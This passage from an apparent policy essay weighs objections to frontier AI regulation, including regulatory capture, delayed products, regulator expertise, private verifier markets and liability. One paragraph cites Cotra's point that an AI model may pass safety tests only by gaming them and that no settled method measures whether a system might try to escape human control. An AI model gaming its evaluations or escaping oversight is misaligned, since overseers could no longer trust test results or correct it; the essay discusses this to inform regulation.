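David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He objects that large companies can afford evaluators, lawyers and delays that would ruin a smaller competitor. Anthropic would benefit from this advantage, whatever Amodei's motives are.

Lawmakers have tried to answer this objection by exempting small firms. The draft Great American AI Act covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, and the state laws impose some duties only on larger companies. These exemptions protect start-ups, but not a well-funded challenger that has to wait for approval while established companies keep selling their existing models. The objection is therefore stronger against MONITOR's approval rule than against incident reports, which take little work to write.

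Critics also worry that an approval rule would delay useful products. It would sometimes keep a safe and valuable model from patients, scientists or businesses, and nobody would count what they lost. Amodei's waiting period addresses this concern better because it restricts the use of a model to build its successor. Customers could in principle use the model during the wait, but they would get the successor later.

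The most difficult objection is that regulators may not understand what they are regulating. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a release check binds developers only as far as the government's testing centre has the staff and tools to keep up. The law can also fall behind. Amodei wrote in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. At that speed, 18 months is a long time to wait for most of SAFE AI's measures to begin.

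In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, proposes a competitive market of independent verifiers. Private firms could probably hire experts faster than a government agency could. But credit rating agencies also competed, and they raised their ratings when a rival was more lenient. A market of verifiers would be much safer if the government assigned them to developers and paid them from a common fund, as in Gujarat. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, the government might assess them faster and more independently itself.

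Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of auditing safety claims, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test only because it learned in training to game that test. An official certificate based on such results could make people overconfident.

That is a strong argument against relying on a pass mark, but a weaker one against outside checks in general. An evaluator doesn't need a complete science of AI risk to find that a test environment is connected to the internet or that nobody reads the monitoring alerts. Liability would also help, because it makes a company pay for harm even when the regulator had no test that could predict it. But the Institute for Security and Technology calls liability the hardest part to turn into a workable standard,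 and it comes too late for harm too large for the company to ever pay for.
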